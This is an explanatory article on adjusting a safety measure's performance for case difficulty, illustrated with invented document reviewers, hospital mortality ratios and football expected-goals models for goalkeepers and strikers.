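# Measuring the effect of a safety intervention net of case difficulty

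## Why a raw success rate misleads

Difficulty adjustment, which medical statisticians call risk adjustment or case-mix adjustment, is a family of methods for judging how well a safety measure worked when some of its cases were harder than others. The measure might be a surgeon, a car's braking system, a filter on an AI model's output, or an official who checks other people's decisions. Its raw failure rate depends on the cases as well as on the measure. A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will probably lose more of them than a colleague who takes the healthiest, and may still be the better surgeon. Difficulty adjustment estimates how often the same cases would have ended in failure under a stated alternative, and compares that estimate with what happened.

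### Two reviewers

In an invented example, two people review engineering documents before release. Every document contains one fault, and a review fails if the reviewer misses it. The average reviewer misses 5% of the faults that are easy to spot and 50% of the hard ones. Reviewer A gets 90 documents with easy faults and 10 with hard ones, and misses 10 faults. Reviewer B gets 20 documents with easy faults and 80 with hard ones, and misses 30.

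An average reviewer would have missed 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.50 = 9.5 faults in A's pile and 20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.50 = 41 in B's. A missed 10, which is 0.5 more than the average reviewer would have, and B missed 30, which is 11 fewer. So B did better than A once difficulty is taken into account, even though B missed three times as many faults.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy / hard documents | 90 / 10 | 20 / 80 |
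| Observed failures (O) | 10 | 30 |
| Raw failure rate | 10% | 30% |
| Expected failures (E) | 9.5 | 41 |
| Failures prevented (E − O) | −0.5 | 11 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) | 1.05 | 0.73 |

A *case* is one occasion on which the safety measure could act, here one document. The *case mix* is the combination of easy and hard cases that a performer faced. *Difficulty* is the probability that a case ends in failure under a stated baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. A hard document has a difficulty of 0.50 when the baseline is the average reviewer, but its difficulty would be lower if the baseline were a panel of experts.

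The *baseline model* is the rule or statistical model that supplies these probabilities. The one for the reviewers has two lines, and hospital statisticians use far longer ones, but the calculation is the same. In an example from *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, 3% of men aged 60 to 64 with pneumonia would die in a standard hospital, so a hospital that admits 200 of them has six expected deaths in that group.

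*Expected failures* (E) are the sum of the baseline probabilities over all the cases that a performer faced. If the difficulties of n cases are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

*Observed failures* (O) is the number of those cases that failed. *Failures prevented* is E − O, and the *observed-to-expected ratio* is O/E, where a value below 1 means fewer failures than the model predicted. E may not be a whole number, since it is an average over possible outcomes. OHID, England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, defines excess deaths as actual deaths minus expected deaths, the reverse of E − O, so a positive number means more deaths than expected.

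Real lists of raw rates mislead in the same way as the two reviewers' rates. In March 1986 the US government published death rates for hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and Barlow Hospital in Los Angeles had the highest rate in California. *Misinterpretation of Hospital Death Rate Data Feared* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) attributed this to Barlow taking mostly terminally ill patients with lung disease. The hospital's medical director said three-quarters of its admissions were patients on mechanical ventilators referred by other hospitals.

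The table does not show that B is a better reviewer than A, because it compares each of them with the average reviewer on a different pile of documents. Suppose B's 30 misses were 10 of the 20 easy faults and 20 of the 80 hard ones, so that B is very good with hard documents but poor with easy ones. At those rates B would miss 47.5 of the faults in A's pile, where A missed 10. *The Counterfactual Combine* (Susmann and D'Alessandro, 2026), which applies hospital statistics to athletes, explains that each performer's score is an average over that performer's own cases, so the scores do not yield a straightforward ranking. Ranking performers requires an estimate of how they would all do on the same set of cases.

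### The difference and the ratio

E − O is a number of failures, so it grows with the caseload. If B handled ten times as many cases to the same standard and with the same mix, the failures prevented would rise from 11 to 110, while O/E would stay at 0.73. E − O is the better guide to how much harm a measure averted or where more effort would avert the most, while O/E is better for comparing how well performers with different caseloads do relative to what the baseline predicts for them.

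Ranking hospitals by the difference between observed and target infections can lead to very different choices from ranking them by the ratio of observed to predicted infections. In *Targeted Assessment for Prevention of Healthcare-Associated Infections*, Soe, Gould and colleagues (2015) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied the urinary-catheter infections that 3,639 hospitals reported for 2013. The national goal was a 25% cut, so they set each hospital a target of 75% of its predicted infections and subtracted the target from the observed number. A positive difference is the number of infections the hospital still has to prevent. Reaching the national goal meant preventing 10,040 infections. This required targeting 293 hospitals when they started with the largest differences, but 700 when they started with the highest ratios, because a small hospital can have a very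 high ratio from only a few infections. They also warned against using the difference to compare hospitals in public reports, since it tends to single out large hospitals.

The ratio is unstable when the expected count, E, is small. *Surgeon-specific differences in recurrence rates among patients undergoing burr hole evacuation* covers eight surgeons who drain blood from around the brain. An operation counts as a failure if the blood comes back. One surgeon had 14 operations, 1.29 expected recurrences and none observed, so the ratio was zero, which looks perfect. One recurrence would have made it 0.78, and two would have made it 1.55. The difference, about one recurrence fewer than expected, is a less misleading description of the same record.

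Some publishers turn the ratio back into a rate because readers find a percentage easier to understand. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* describes how five US states do this for heart surgeons. They divide each surgeon's observed death rate by the expected rate, then multiply by the statewide death rate. If reviewers missed 20% of faults overall, the same calculation would give A an adjusted rate of 21% and B just under 15%. The adjusted rate is still O/E multiplied by a constant, even though it looks like a raw rate, so the warning about ranking applies to it too.

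### Better than peers, or better than nothing

The 41 expected failures in B's row are based on the average reviewer, so B's 11 measures how B did compared with how colleagues would have done on the same documents. A manager deciding whether to pay for reviewers at all needs to know what would have happened to the documents with no reviewer. The subtraction is the same in both cases, and only the probabilities that go into E change.

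Suppose that authors recheck their own documents when no reviewer is available, and that they miss 20% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones. Without a reviewer, A's pile would then have produced 18 + 9 = 27 failures and B's pile 4 + 72 = 76. If instead nobody checks the documents, every fault gets through and every document has a difficulty of 1.

| Baseline | A: expected | A: prevented | B: expected | B: prevented |
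|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer | 9.5 | −0.5 | 41 | 11 |
| Authors recheck their own work | 27 | 17 | 76 | 46 |
| No check at all | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 |

The observed failures, 10 and 30, are the same in every row. A is slightly worse than the average reviewer but still stopped 17 faults that the authors would have let through. If the baseline is no check at all, every fault would have got out, so the failures prevented are the faults caught. A comes out ahead of B on this baseline because faults were easier to catch in A's pile.

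Comparing a reviewer with peers also can't show whether the peers are any good. Scott (2015) points out in *Where Does Risk-Adjusted Mortality Fit Into a Safety Measurement Program?* that even if every hospital were reasonably safe, some would have death ratios above the average, because the measure is relative. Likewise, if reviewers as a group let through more faults than the authors would have alone, some reviewers would still have a positive E − O against the average reviewer, and a manager would be wrong to read those scores as evidence that reviewing helps.

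The English health service's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) makes a relative comparison between the deaths at each hospital trust and the number expected from average England figures, given the trust's patients. For the year to March 2026, it put 8 of 118 trusts below their expected range, 11 above it and 99 inside. It also advises against treating the gap between observed and expected deaths as a count of avoidable deaths. That is the right advice, since even the average trust has some avoidable deaths.

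### When the difference is an effect

E − O is the effect of an intervention only if the baseline gives the outcomes that would have occurred without that intervention, so "without" must be defined. For the manager, it means no reviewer. For B's score against colleagues, it means that an average reviewer handles the same documents, so B's 11 can also be an effect, that of giving the pile to B instead of to a typical colleague.

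A little algebra shows what a wrong baseline costs. Let Q be the number of failures that the same cases would really have produced, on average, without the intervention. Then

E − O = (Q − O) + (E − Q)

The part in the first bracket is the effect, apart from chance. The rest is the baseline's error, which is added to the result in full. Suppose whoever assigns the documents kept the hardest of the hard ones away from B, so that an average reviewer would have missed only 40% of B's hard faults. Q is then 1 + 32 = 33. B prevented 3 failures, and the other 8 of the apparent 11 come from the baseline's error. Nobody could tell this from the totals of 41 and 30.

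Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, treat expected deaths as a counterfactual, the number of deaths a group would have had at the standard population's rates. O/E then estimates a causal effect on that group if people of the same age, inside and outside the group, would have had the same risk under the same conditions. For the reviewers, this means that B's hard documents must be as hard as everyone else's hard documents.

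Susmann and D'Alessandro reach the same requirement in their work on sport. They imagine reassigning a player's attempts at random to other players, either to those likely to face attempts of that kind or to anyone in the league with equal chance. They count successes, whereas this report counts failures, so their observed-minus-expected success rate equals the expected-minus-observed failure rate used here, and a positive value is good in both. Reassigning attempts to anyone in the league also requires that every other player had some chance of facing each kind of attempt. If only one kicker ever plays in freezing open stadiums, there are no data on how other kickers would do there.

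Failing to adjust for one feature can reverse a conclusion. In 1882, the Danish economist Harald Westergaard examined the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 (figures reprinted by Keiding and Clayton). There were 341 deaths, compared with 301 expected from national death rates by age, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the profession looked healthy. The doctors had spent about four-fifths of those years in Copenhagen or the provincial towns, where mortality was higher for everybody. Westergaard advised subdividing until further subdivision no longer changes the answer, which is sensible but works only for recorded features.

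Century City Hospital treated 41 Medicare patients for heart attack in 1984, and none died. The American figures of 1986 gave a predicted death rate of 23.3%, or between nine and ten deaths, but the prediction did not account for the hospital's admissions policy. Its executive director told the Los Angeles Times that the hospital accepted only elective heart patients and that the very sick went elsewhere. E − O is 9.6, but few people who knew about the policy would credit the hospital with saving nine lives.

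### Where the method came from

The method of comparing actual deaths with expected deaths began with life insurance. *The Method of Expected Number of Deaths, 1786-1886-1986* (Keiding, 1987) traces the first full calculation to William Dale, who in 1777 was trying to prove that a London annuity society was financially unsound. Dale applied a standard life table to the members year by year and got 163 expected deaths, but only 93 had occurred. He presumed this was because people who trusted their own constitutions were the ones who bought annuities, not because membership prolonged life. Later writers seem to have forgotten the method and reinvented it. In 1844 the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected to comparing districts by average age at death, which was 23.19 years in Sheffield and 29.06 in London. He calculated that Sheffield's figure would be 28.14 if it had London's age structure. William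 Farr, at the office of the Registrar-General, then compared London's 57,582 deaths a year with the 36,179 expected at the rates of England's healthiest districts, and called the remaining 21,403 "unnatural deaths". Farr was measuring London against a good standard, whereas Dale had used a general life table.

Modern hospital comparisons gradually replaced the life table with statistical models of individual patients. The models behind the American lists of March 1986 had almost no measure of how ill the patients were, according to Blumberg's *Comments on HCFA hospital death rate statistical outliers* (1987). The next release, in December 1987, covered 5,971 hospitals. GAO's *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988), an audit for the US Senate, describes how the Medicare agency had by then estimated expected death rates from patients' risk factors within 17 groups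 of diagnoses. The agency cautioned that the difference between observed and expected deaths did not directly measure quality of care. Football's expected goals, which give every shot a probability of going in, use the same calculation.

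## Predicting the outcome of each case

A football goalkeeper is a useful example of a safety measure because the difficulty of the shots a keeper faces depends mostly on the opponents and the keeper's own defenders. Each shot is a case, and each goal conceded is a failure. Analysts call a shot's probability of becoming a goal its *expected goals* value, or xG, so a keeper's E is the sum of the xG values of the shots faced.

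### Building the model

A goalkeeper faces only about 150 shots on target in a season, according to *What drives a goalkeepers' decisions?* (2022). That is too few to build a model from, so analysts pool the shots of many players. In *How data availability affects the ability to learn good xG models*, Robberechts and Davis measured how many shots a model needs by training on random samples from six seasons of the English Premier League and predicting the shots of the next season. A simple model with five features stopped improving after about 6,000 shots, roughly two-thirds of a season. A model with 47 features needed about three times as many, and the most flexible model was still improving slightly after five seasons.

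Using data from older seasons or other countries' leagues did little harm, but mixing shots from two data companies made the predictions worse. The companies' recorded locations for the same shot can differ by a couple of metres. For a baseline model, recording every case the same way seems to matter more than using recent or local cases.

The next step is to choose features that describe how hard each shot was. The five basic features are the shot's two coordinates, its distance from the centre of the goal, the angle between the posts as the shooter sees them, and whether the player used head or foot. The larger set adds the two actions before the shot, such as a cross or a fast run upfield. Robberechts and Davis left out where the shot ended, because a ball that ended up behind the line and between the posts is a goal, so including its end location would give the model the outcome it is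 meant to predict.

The simplest common model is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ₀ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a goal, p / (1 − p) is the odds, z₁, z₂ and so on are the features, and the γs are weights. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the recorded goals and misses as likely as possible. In a model from *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024), the weight for a header is −1.29, so a header has e to the power −1.29, or about 0.27, times the odds of a kick from the same spot. If the kick has a 30% chance of going in, the header has about a 10.5% chance.

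Logistic regression gives each feature the same effect on the log-odds everywhere on the pitch, unless the analyst adds terms for combinations of features. Boosted trees find such combinations automatically. They start from a rough prediction and add a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In *A Data Driven Goalkeeper Evaluation Framework*, Yam used boosted trees to rate keepers for the data company StatsBomb. The most important features included the shot's distance, the speed of the attack, how closely defenders crowded the space in front of goal, and where the ball would cross the goal line.

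### Checking the probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Each shot happens only once, so analysts check calibration by grouping shots with similar predictions and counting the goals in each group. If the model is calibrated, about 300 of 1,000 shots rated near 30% should have gone in.

Many earlier football models were evaluated with a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on whether goals tend to get higher predictions than misses. Halving every predicted probability would not change this area, but it would halve every keeper's E. Robberechts and Davis recommend the Brier score instead, the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and wrong probabilities raise it even when they rank the shots correctly.

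Their Premier League models scored between 0.078 and 0.081. If a tenth of all shots go in, giving every shot a 10% chance would score 0.09, so even a good model leaves most of the uncertainty about a single shot. E requires accurate totals, which a calibrated model can supply without predicting which shots will go in.

The predicted totals also have to match the actual totals for easy and hard shots separately. Suppose 5% of long shots go in but the model predicts 7%, and an opposite error on close shots cancels this out overall. A keeper who faces 100 long shots then gets credit for preventing two goals that nobody would have scored. Yam makes the same point about keepers who face mostly low-probability or mostly high-probability shots, and checks the predictions against results across the whole range of probabilities.

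### From probabilities to goals saved

StatsBomb's *Intro to Goalkeeper Analysis* works through the 2017/18 season of David De Gea, then at Manchester United. The model's probabilities for the non-penalty shots De Gea faced add up to 38 goals. He conceded 25, so E − O is 13. StatsBomb calls this *goals saved above average*, and other analysts call it goals saved above expectation.

The table gives the same calculation for five keepers from Yam's list for that season. (The list prints 24 goals conceded for De Gea, but its own save rate and its figure of 13 goals saved both imply 25.)

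| Keeper | Shots on target | Save rate | Expected (E) | Conceded (O) | E − O | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gea, Manchester United | 142 | 82.4% | 38.0 | 25 | 13.0 | 0.66 |
| Fabianski, Swansea City | 190 | 74.2% | 57.6 | 49 | 8.6 | 0.85 |
| Hennessey, Crystal Palace | 129 | 70.5% | 39.1 | 38 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| Courtois, Chelsea | 109 | 72.5% | 28.0 | 30 | −2.0 | 1.07 |
| Ederson, Manchester City | 79 | 68.4% | 21.1 | 25 | −3.9 | 1.18 |

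Fabianski conceded almost twice as many goals as Ederson, but he conceded fewer than the model predicted, while Ederson conceded more. Save rates can also mislead. Courtois saved a larger share of shots than Hennessey, but the model predicted that an average keeper would save 74.3% of the shots Courtois faced and 69.7% of those Hennessey faced.

Luck can distort a goalkeeper's record over a single season, and far more over a few weeks. Joe Hart conceded 34 goals in 2017/18 against 27.2 expected, which put him near the bottom of the league. Early in the next season, he was briefly one place above De Gea in StatsBomb's rankings.

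### When to make the prediction

The model behind these figures is a *post-shot* model. It makes its prediction after the ball has left the shooter's foot, and it uses the ball's path. An ordinary expected goals model stops at the moment of the shot. The two can give opposite verdicts on the same keeper, as Hudl Statsbomb's *A New Way to Measure Keepers' Shot Stopping* shows with Bournemouth's 2017/18 season:

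| Baseline for Bournemouth | Expected | Conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shot model, all shots | just under 58 | 59 |
| Pre-shot model, shots on target only | about 29 | 58 |
| Post-shot model, shots on target only | just over 60 | 58 |

One of the 59 goals was an own goal. The middle row makes the keeper, Asmir Begovic, look dreadful, but it would do the same to any keeper. A pre-shot model assigns expected goals to all shots, including the 379 that never reached Bournemouth's goal, while every goal comes from a shot on target. Dropping the off-target shots therefore removes half of the expected goals without removing any actual goals.

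Counting all the shots, as in the first row, removes that problem but rates the keeper partly on how well opponents aimed. Stats Perform's *Enhancing Expected Goals on Target* describes a James Maddison free kick that had a 12% chance of becoming a goal before he struck it, and a 73% chance once the ball was curling round the wall towards the inside of the near post. A keeper beaten by that shot loses 0.88 of a goal on the pre-shot baseline and 0.27 on the post-shot one. The post-shot figure is fairer to the keeper, who didn't affect Maddison's aim.

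Moving the prediction later also leaves some of the keeper's own work out of the measurement. A keeper who comes off the line quickly can leave the striker so little room that the shot goes wide. That shot is not a case in a post-shot model, so the keeper gets no credit for it. A keeper who catches a cross before an attacker can reach it gets no credit either.

Yam measured this second skill separately, by predicting the chance that an average keeper would collect each cross or long pass. The model used the ball's initial path rather than where the pass ended, because a caught ball ends in the keeper's hands. De Gea came 16th in the league on this measure and Ederson 4th. So De Gea was the best at stopping shots, but he probably allowed some shots that a keeper like Ederson would have prevented, and the 13 goals saved don't measure how many.

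Analysts also have to decide whether to include the keeper's position in the model. Yam left it out on purpose. A well-placed keeper makes a shot harder to score, so a model that includes the keeper's position predicts fewer goals and gives the keeper less credit for standing in the right place. Stats Perform's newer model includes it. In one of the company's examples, a shot from 14 metres had a 26% chance of becoming a goal before it was struck. The chance rose to 95% with the ball heading for one bottom corner and the keeper at the other side of the goal. A keeper who conceded that shot would lose only 0.05 of a goal, even if they were standing there by mistake.

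The newer model therefore measures only the save, given where the keeper was, while Yam's measures positioning and saving together. Either can be useful, but Yam's is closer to the value of having that keeper in goal. Similarly, if a document reviewer asks authors to rewrite confusing passages before the review starts, the baseline should use the difficulty of the document as it first arrived, so that the reviewer's own work doesn't make the case look easy.

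### When strong performers set the average

A baseline fitted to all performers' cases describes the average case, so performers with many cases count for more in it. If those performers are also better than most, the baseline predicts better outcomes than an average performer would get, and their own scores come out too low, a problem called *training contamination*.

Suppose 100 hard documents make up the training data. Reviewer B handled 80 of them and missed 24, or 30%. Colleagues handled the other 20 and missed 10, or 50%. At the colleagues' rate, B would have missed 40, so B prevented 16 failures. But a model fitted to all 100 documents learns a miss rate of 34%. At that rate, B would have missed 27.2, so B appears to have prevented only 3.2 failures. B's own results lower the baseline, which hides most of B's advantage even though the model is perfectly calibrated on the data as a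 whole.

Davis and Robberechts found signs of this in football finishing. They studied shooters, so goals are successes here and a positive observed-minus-expected score is good. Players who shoot often scored from a larger share of their shots than players who shoot rarely, at every distance and for both kicks and headers. Strong finishers therefore supply a disproportionate share of the training data.

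To measure the effect, they fitted a model to one season of shots from Europe's five biggest leagues, leaving out Lionel Messi's. Over his career in their data, Messi scored 127.6 more goals than this model predicted. They then added 4,000 simulated shots by finishers 25% better than average and refitted the model. Messi's surplus fell by about 5%, to 120.8, although his shots were the same.

Their remedy, *multi-calibration*, adjusts the model's probabilities until they match the results within each of several groups. They used nine groups, one for each combination of three playing positions and three levels of shooting frequency. Each group gives its own version of the average player. Weighting the groups by number of players instead of number of shots keeps frequent shooters from counting more than other players in the overall average.

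Messi scored 375 goals from 1,862 shots in open play. The results on three baselines were:

| Baseline | Expected goals | Goals above expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| Average attacker who shoots often | 274.3 | 100.7 |
| Groups weighted by number of players | 225.0 | 150.0 |

The difference between 127.6 and 150.0 is an estimate of how much the contamination had hidden. The estimate relies on position and shooting frequency as proxies for skill, which nobody can observe directly. The correction changed players' surpluses much more than their ranking. In the 2015/16 Premier League, Sergio Agüero's surplus rose from 6.5 to 6.9, and the ranking hardly changed. A club could therefore probably ignore contamination when choosing between two strikers, but it would need to correct for it when estimating how many goals a striker is worth.

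They have two complaints about the metric besides contamination. One is that it combines different skills and includes shots that are weak evidence of any of them. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.6 goals more than expected over five seasons, but only 9.0 more than expected once they dropped 17 deflected shots out of 289. The other is that luck outweighs the differences between players. In their simulations, a finisher 25% better than average who takes 100 shots a season has only a 70% chance of scoring more than expected in at least four seasons out of five.

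It is harder to tell which way contamination biases the baseline for goalkeepers. Good strikers get more shots, but a keeper doesn't face more shots by being good. Keepers behind weak defences face the most shots, so the baseline is weighted towards them whether they are good or bad.

### Adjusting for who faces each case

Bajons and Kook (2025), in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, reply that the metric is sounder than its critics suggest and that a second regression can correct for much of the contamination. They first show that observed minus expected goals is a familiar quantity in statistics.

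Let Yⱼ be 1 if shot j was a goal and 0 if it was not, and let Zⱼ be the features of the shot. Let Xⱼ be 1 if the player being rated took the shot and 0 if somebody else did. A logistic regression with a term for that player is

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = βXⱼ + γ·Zⱼ

where β is the player's effect on the log-odds of a goal and γ·Zⱼ is the weighted sum of the features. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the results, is the sum over all shots of

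Yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − Yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)

Raising the log-odds of shot j very slightly changes its term at the rate Yⱼ − pⱼ, and β affects the log-odds only where Xⱼ is 1. So the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β is Σ (Yⱼ − pⱼ)Xⱼ. At β = 0 the player has no effect, and pⱼ is just the ordinary baseline probability, h(Zⱼ). The slope there is

Σ (Yⱼ − h(Zⱼ)) Xⱼ

This is the player's goals minus the player's expected goals. Statisticians call it the *score* and use it in a standard test of whether β differs from zero. A positive score means the model would fit better if it treated the player as an above-average finisher.

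The usual error margins for this test rely on the logistic model being right, and analysts mostly use boosted trees. Bajons and Kook therefore add a second regression, f(Zⱼ), which predicts from the same features how likely it was that this particular player took the shot. The *residualised* metric is

R = Σ (Yⱼ − h(Zⱼ)) (Xⱼ − f(Zⱼ))

The sum now runs over every shot in the data, including those by other players. The first bracket is the difference between the result and the prediction. The second is the difference between Xⱼ, which marks whether the player took the shot, and f(Zⱼ), the chance that the player would take it. For goalkeepers, Xⱼ marks whether the keeper faced the shot, and f(Zⱼ) is the chance of that keeper facing it. A minus sign then goes in front so that a positive R means failures prevented.

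Suppose a shot has a 30% chance of going in and a given keeper has a 2% chance of facing it. If this keeper faces and saves it, the keeper's R rises by 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294. If another keeper saves an identical shot, the first keeper's R falls by 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, because the save is slight evidence that such shots are easier to save than the model predicted.

The 100 hard documents show how this protects against a contaminated baseline. B handled 80 of them, so f is 0.8 for every document. If h is the baseline miss rate, B's documents contribute (24 − 80h) × 0.2 to the sum, and the colleagues' contribute (10 − 20h) × (−0.8). The terms with h cancel, leaving a total of −3.2, which means 3.2 failures prevented after the change of sign. R is therefore the same with the contaminated baseline of 34% as with the clean one of 50%, whereas the ordinary metric gave 3.2 with the first and 16 with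 the second.

But the stable answer is 3.2, even though B prevented 16 failures compared with colleagues. The proof in Bajons and Kook's appendix explains why. R weights the gap between a performer and everyone else by f(1 − f), where f is the performer's share of the cases of one kind. R therefore falls well short of the number of failures prevented when one performer handles most of those cases. Here R is 100 documents × 0.8 × 0.2 × a gap of 20 percentage points, which is 3.2. For a keeper who faces one in a hundred of the shots of each kind, the shortfall is only about 1%. For a reviewer who gets nearly all the hard cases, R can show whether the reviewer is better than others, but it is a poor measure of how many failures the reviewer prevented.

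In real data neither regression is exact. The error margins for R hold if the average squared error of h, multiplied by that of f, shrinks faster than 1/N as the number of shots N grows. One regression can therefore be fairly rough if the other is accurate enough. The method also requires every player to have some chance of facing every kind of shot, as did Susmann and D'Alessandro's reassignment of attempts.

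Bajons and Kook used 45,197 shots from the 2015/16 season of the five big leagues, of which 4,308 were goals. To test the protection against contamination, they added 2,499 shots from Messi's years at Barcelona. The next most frequent shooter in the added data had 607 shots. They fitted three baselines: one to all the shots, one to the 2015/16 shots alone, and one to shots by players with at most 30 each. They then compared the results for 136 players with at least 70 shots each.

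The ordinary metric rose for all the players shown when the baseline came from less data, and it rose most when the baseline came from infrequent shooters. The residualised metric moved much less. This is good evidence that the residualised metric is stable, but not that its values are correct, because nobody knows these players' true skill. Some of the rise in the ordinary metric is also legitimate, since players who rarely shoot are a weaker comparison group and a good striker should beat them by more.

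Bajons and Kook had data on 13,269 shots on target and rated the 147 goalkeepers who faced at least 20 of them. The ordinary and residualised scores agreed almost perfectly, as the small values of f suggest they would. The top eight keepers were better than average at the 5% level, without correction for the number of keepers tested. If all 147 were equally good, about seven would pass that test by chance, so eight passing is weak evidence that keepers differ at all. Bajons and Kook advise a correction when a club bases decisions on such results.

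Bajons and Kook's keeper model also includes features that Yam would leave out. They drop the strength of the keeper's own defence because the keeper is part of it, but they keep the keeper's distance from goal and angle to it. Good positioning therefore adds little to a keeper's score, even if the second regression is done well.

They also acknowledge that the method treats shots as independent once the features are known, although a rebound depends on the save before it. They note that goals are rare, so estimates for players with few shots are unreliable. In the second regression, a poorly tuned model pulled players' scores towards zero, and a very flexible one produced outliers. With only one season of data, they could not test whether a high score in one year predicts a high score in the next.

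In *What If They Took the Shot?*, Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025) used data from the same season. They fitted models to 25,253 shots and predicted the outcomes of 10,447 later ones. Adding a separate effect for each shooter barely improved the predictions, and the estimated differences between the pairs of strikers they compared were small relative to the uncertainty. A baseline can therefore predict outcomes well even when it is unclear which of two performers is better.

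They also limit their comparisons to the recorded chances, since a different striker might never have reached the same position. The same caution applies to Yam's estimate of De Gea's value. At about one league point per goal, Manchester United would have earned 13 fewer points with an average keeper and finished fifth or sixth instead of second. That assumes the replacement would have faced the same 142 shots, but a keeper who came out for more crosses might have faced fewer.

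## Choosing what the baseline stands for

De Gea conceded 13 fewer goals than an average keeper would have from the same shots. With nobody in goal, nearly all of the 142 shots on target would have gone in, so he prevented about 117 goals compared with that baseline. Both figures are correct, but a club choosing between keepers needs the first, because its alternative to De Gea is another keeper.

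The table lists five things a baseline can stand for. They differ in the question they help answer and in what an analyst needs to know to use them.

| Standard | Question | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Peers who usually face such cases | Did this performer do better than whoever normally handles cases like these? | Pooled results on the kinds of case this performer faced |
| A randomly chosen replacement | What would change if a colleague picked at random took over these cases? | Results from every colleague on each of those kinds |
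| A common set of cases for everyone | Who would do best on the same cases? | Results from every performer on every kind of case in the set |
| No intervention | What is the protection worth? | Unprotected cases of the same kinds, or a safe way to work out what would have happened |
| A defined ideal performer | How much room is there for improvement? | A model of what the ideal performer would achieve |

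### Reassigning the cases

Susmann and D'Alessandro define the first three standards in the table by imagining that different people had handled the cases. They count successes, so the formulas below reverse their outcome. Let Y be 1 if a case ends in failure and 0 if it does not, let X be the recorded features of the case, and let A be the performer who handled it. Y(a) is the outcome the case would have had with performer a. The records allow an analyst to estimate three quantities:

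- π(a | X), the chance that performer a gets a case with features X
- μ(a, X), performer a's failure rate on such cases
- m(X), the failure rate on such cases for all performers pooled together

*Direct standardisation* gives every case in the data to performer a. Writing Avg for an average over cases,

direct(a) = Avg[Y(a)] = Avg[μ(a, X)]

The analyst estimates a's failure rate on each kind of case and averages it over all the cases, including those a did not handle. The result is a failure rate, and the analyst can use it to rank handlers because everyone's average covers the same cases.

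*Indirect standardisation* keeps only the cases that performer a faced. It reassigns each one at random, and a colleague who often gets cases of that kind is more likely to receive it. If A* is the performer drawn in this way,

indirect(a) = Avg[Y(A*) | A = a] = Avg[m(X) | A = a]

The bar means that the average covers only a's cases. Multiplying that average by the number of those cases gives the E used in an ordinary hospital death ratio or a goals-saved figure.

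*Random replacement* also keeps a's own cases, but each of the K performers is equally likely to receive each case:

random(a) = Avg[Y(A*) | A = a] = (1/K) Σ Avg[μ(a′, X) | A = a]

where the sum runs over every performer a′. For both of these baselines, subtracting a's observed failure rate gives the failures prevented per case.

The right-hand side of each line is an *identification formula*. It replaces unobserved outcomes with quantities from the records, and it holds only under the assumptions below.

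The choice between pooled peers and a random replacement can matter a great deal when one performer dominates the data. In the earlier example of 100 hard documents, Reviewer B handled 80 and missed 30% of them. Indirect standardisation uses the pooled miss rate, which gives only 3.2 failures prevented by B. If the other 20 documents went to four colleagues who each miss 50%, a random replacement would miss (30 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 46%. That gives 36.8 expected misses on B's 80 documents, so B prevented 12.8. This is still below the 16 that B prevented compared with colleagues alone, because one random draw in five picks B.

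Analysts can also narrow the pool. Susmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation*, mention a hypothetical hospital formed by combining all the hospitals in one area. That is a sensible comparison for a patient who won't travel, but if the area's hospitals are generally bad, a typical one will look fine.

### What the formulas assume

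All three formulas assume no unmeasured difficulty, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, who gets a case is unrelated to how hard it is. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of A given X. Suppose a coach lets a nervous kicker attempt only the kicks that look promising on the day, and the data don't record what the coach noticed. The formulas then overstate the kicker's skill, because some of the kicker's success is due to the coach's caution. Susmann and D'Alessandro acknowledge that no analysis of the same data can verify this assumption.

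The formulas also require *overlap*, which statisticians call positivity. Anyone who might receive a case in the imagined reassignment must have had some real chance of facing a similar one. For direct standardisation, performer *a* must have had a chance of facing every kind of case in the common set. For random replacement, every colleague must have had a chance of facing every kind of case that *a* faced.

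Indirect standardisation needs only that a handled some cases. The pooled failure rate shows why:

m(X) = Σ π(a′ | X) μ(a′, X)

If a colleague never faces cases of some kind, μ(a′, X) is unknown for those cases, but its weight π(a′ | X) is zero, so it doesn't affect the sum. The analyst only needs to estimate the pooled failure rate, not each colleague's, and there are always some data for the pooled rate because a faced the cases.

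Overlap can also be thin rather than absent. An efficient estimate of the direct rate weights the gap between each case's result and its prediction in proportion to 1/π(a | X). If a hospital receives one in 200 patients of some kind, each one it receives has to represent 200. The indirect baseline uses weights proportional to π(a | X), so rare pairings of patient and hospital have little influence. Susmann and colleagues simulated ten hospitals and an outcome whose average ranged from 0 to 2. With 1,000 patients, the average error was 0.575 for the direct measure and 0.026 for the indirect baseline. With 5,000 patients, the errors were 0.017 and 0.011.

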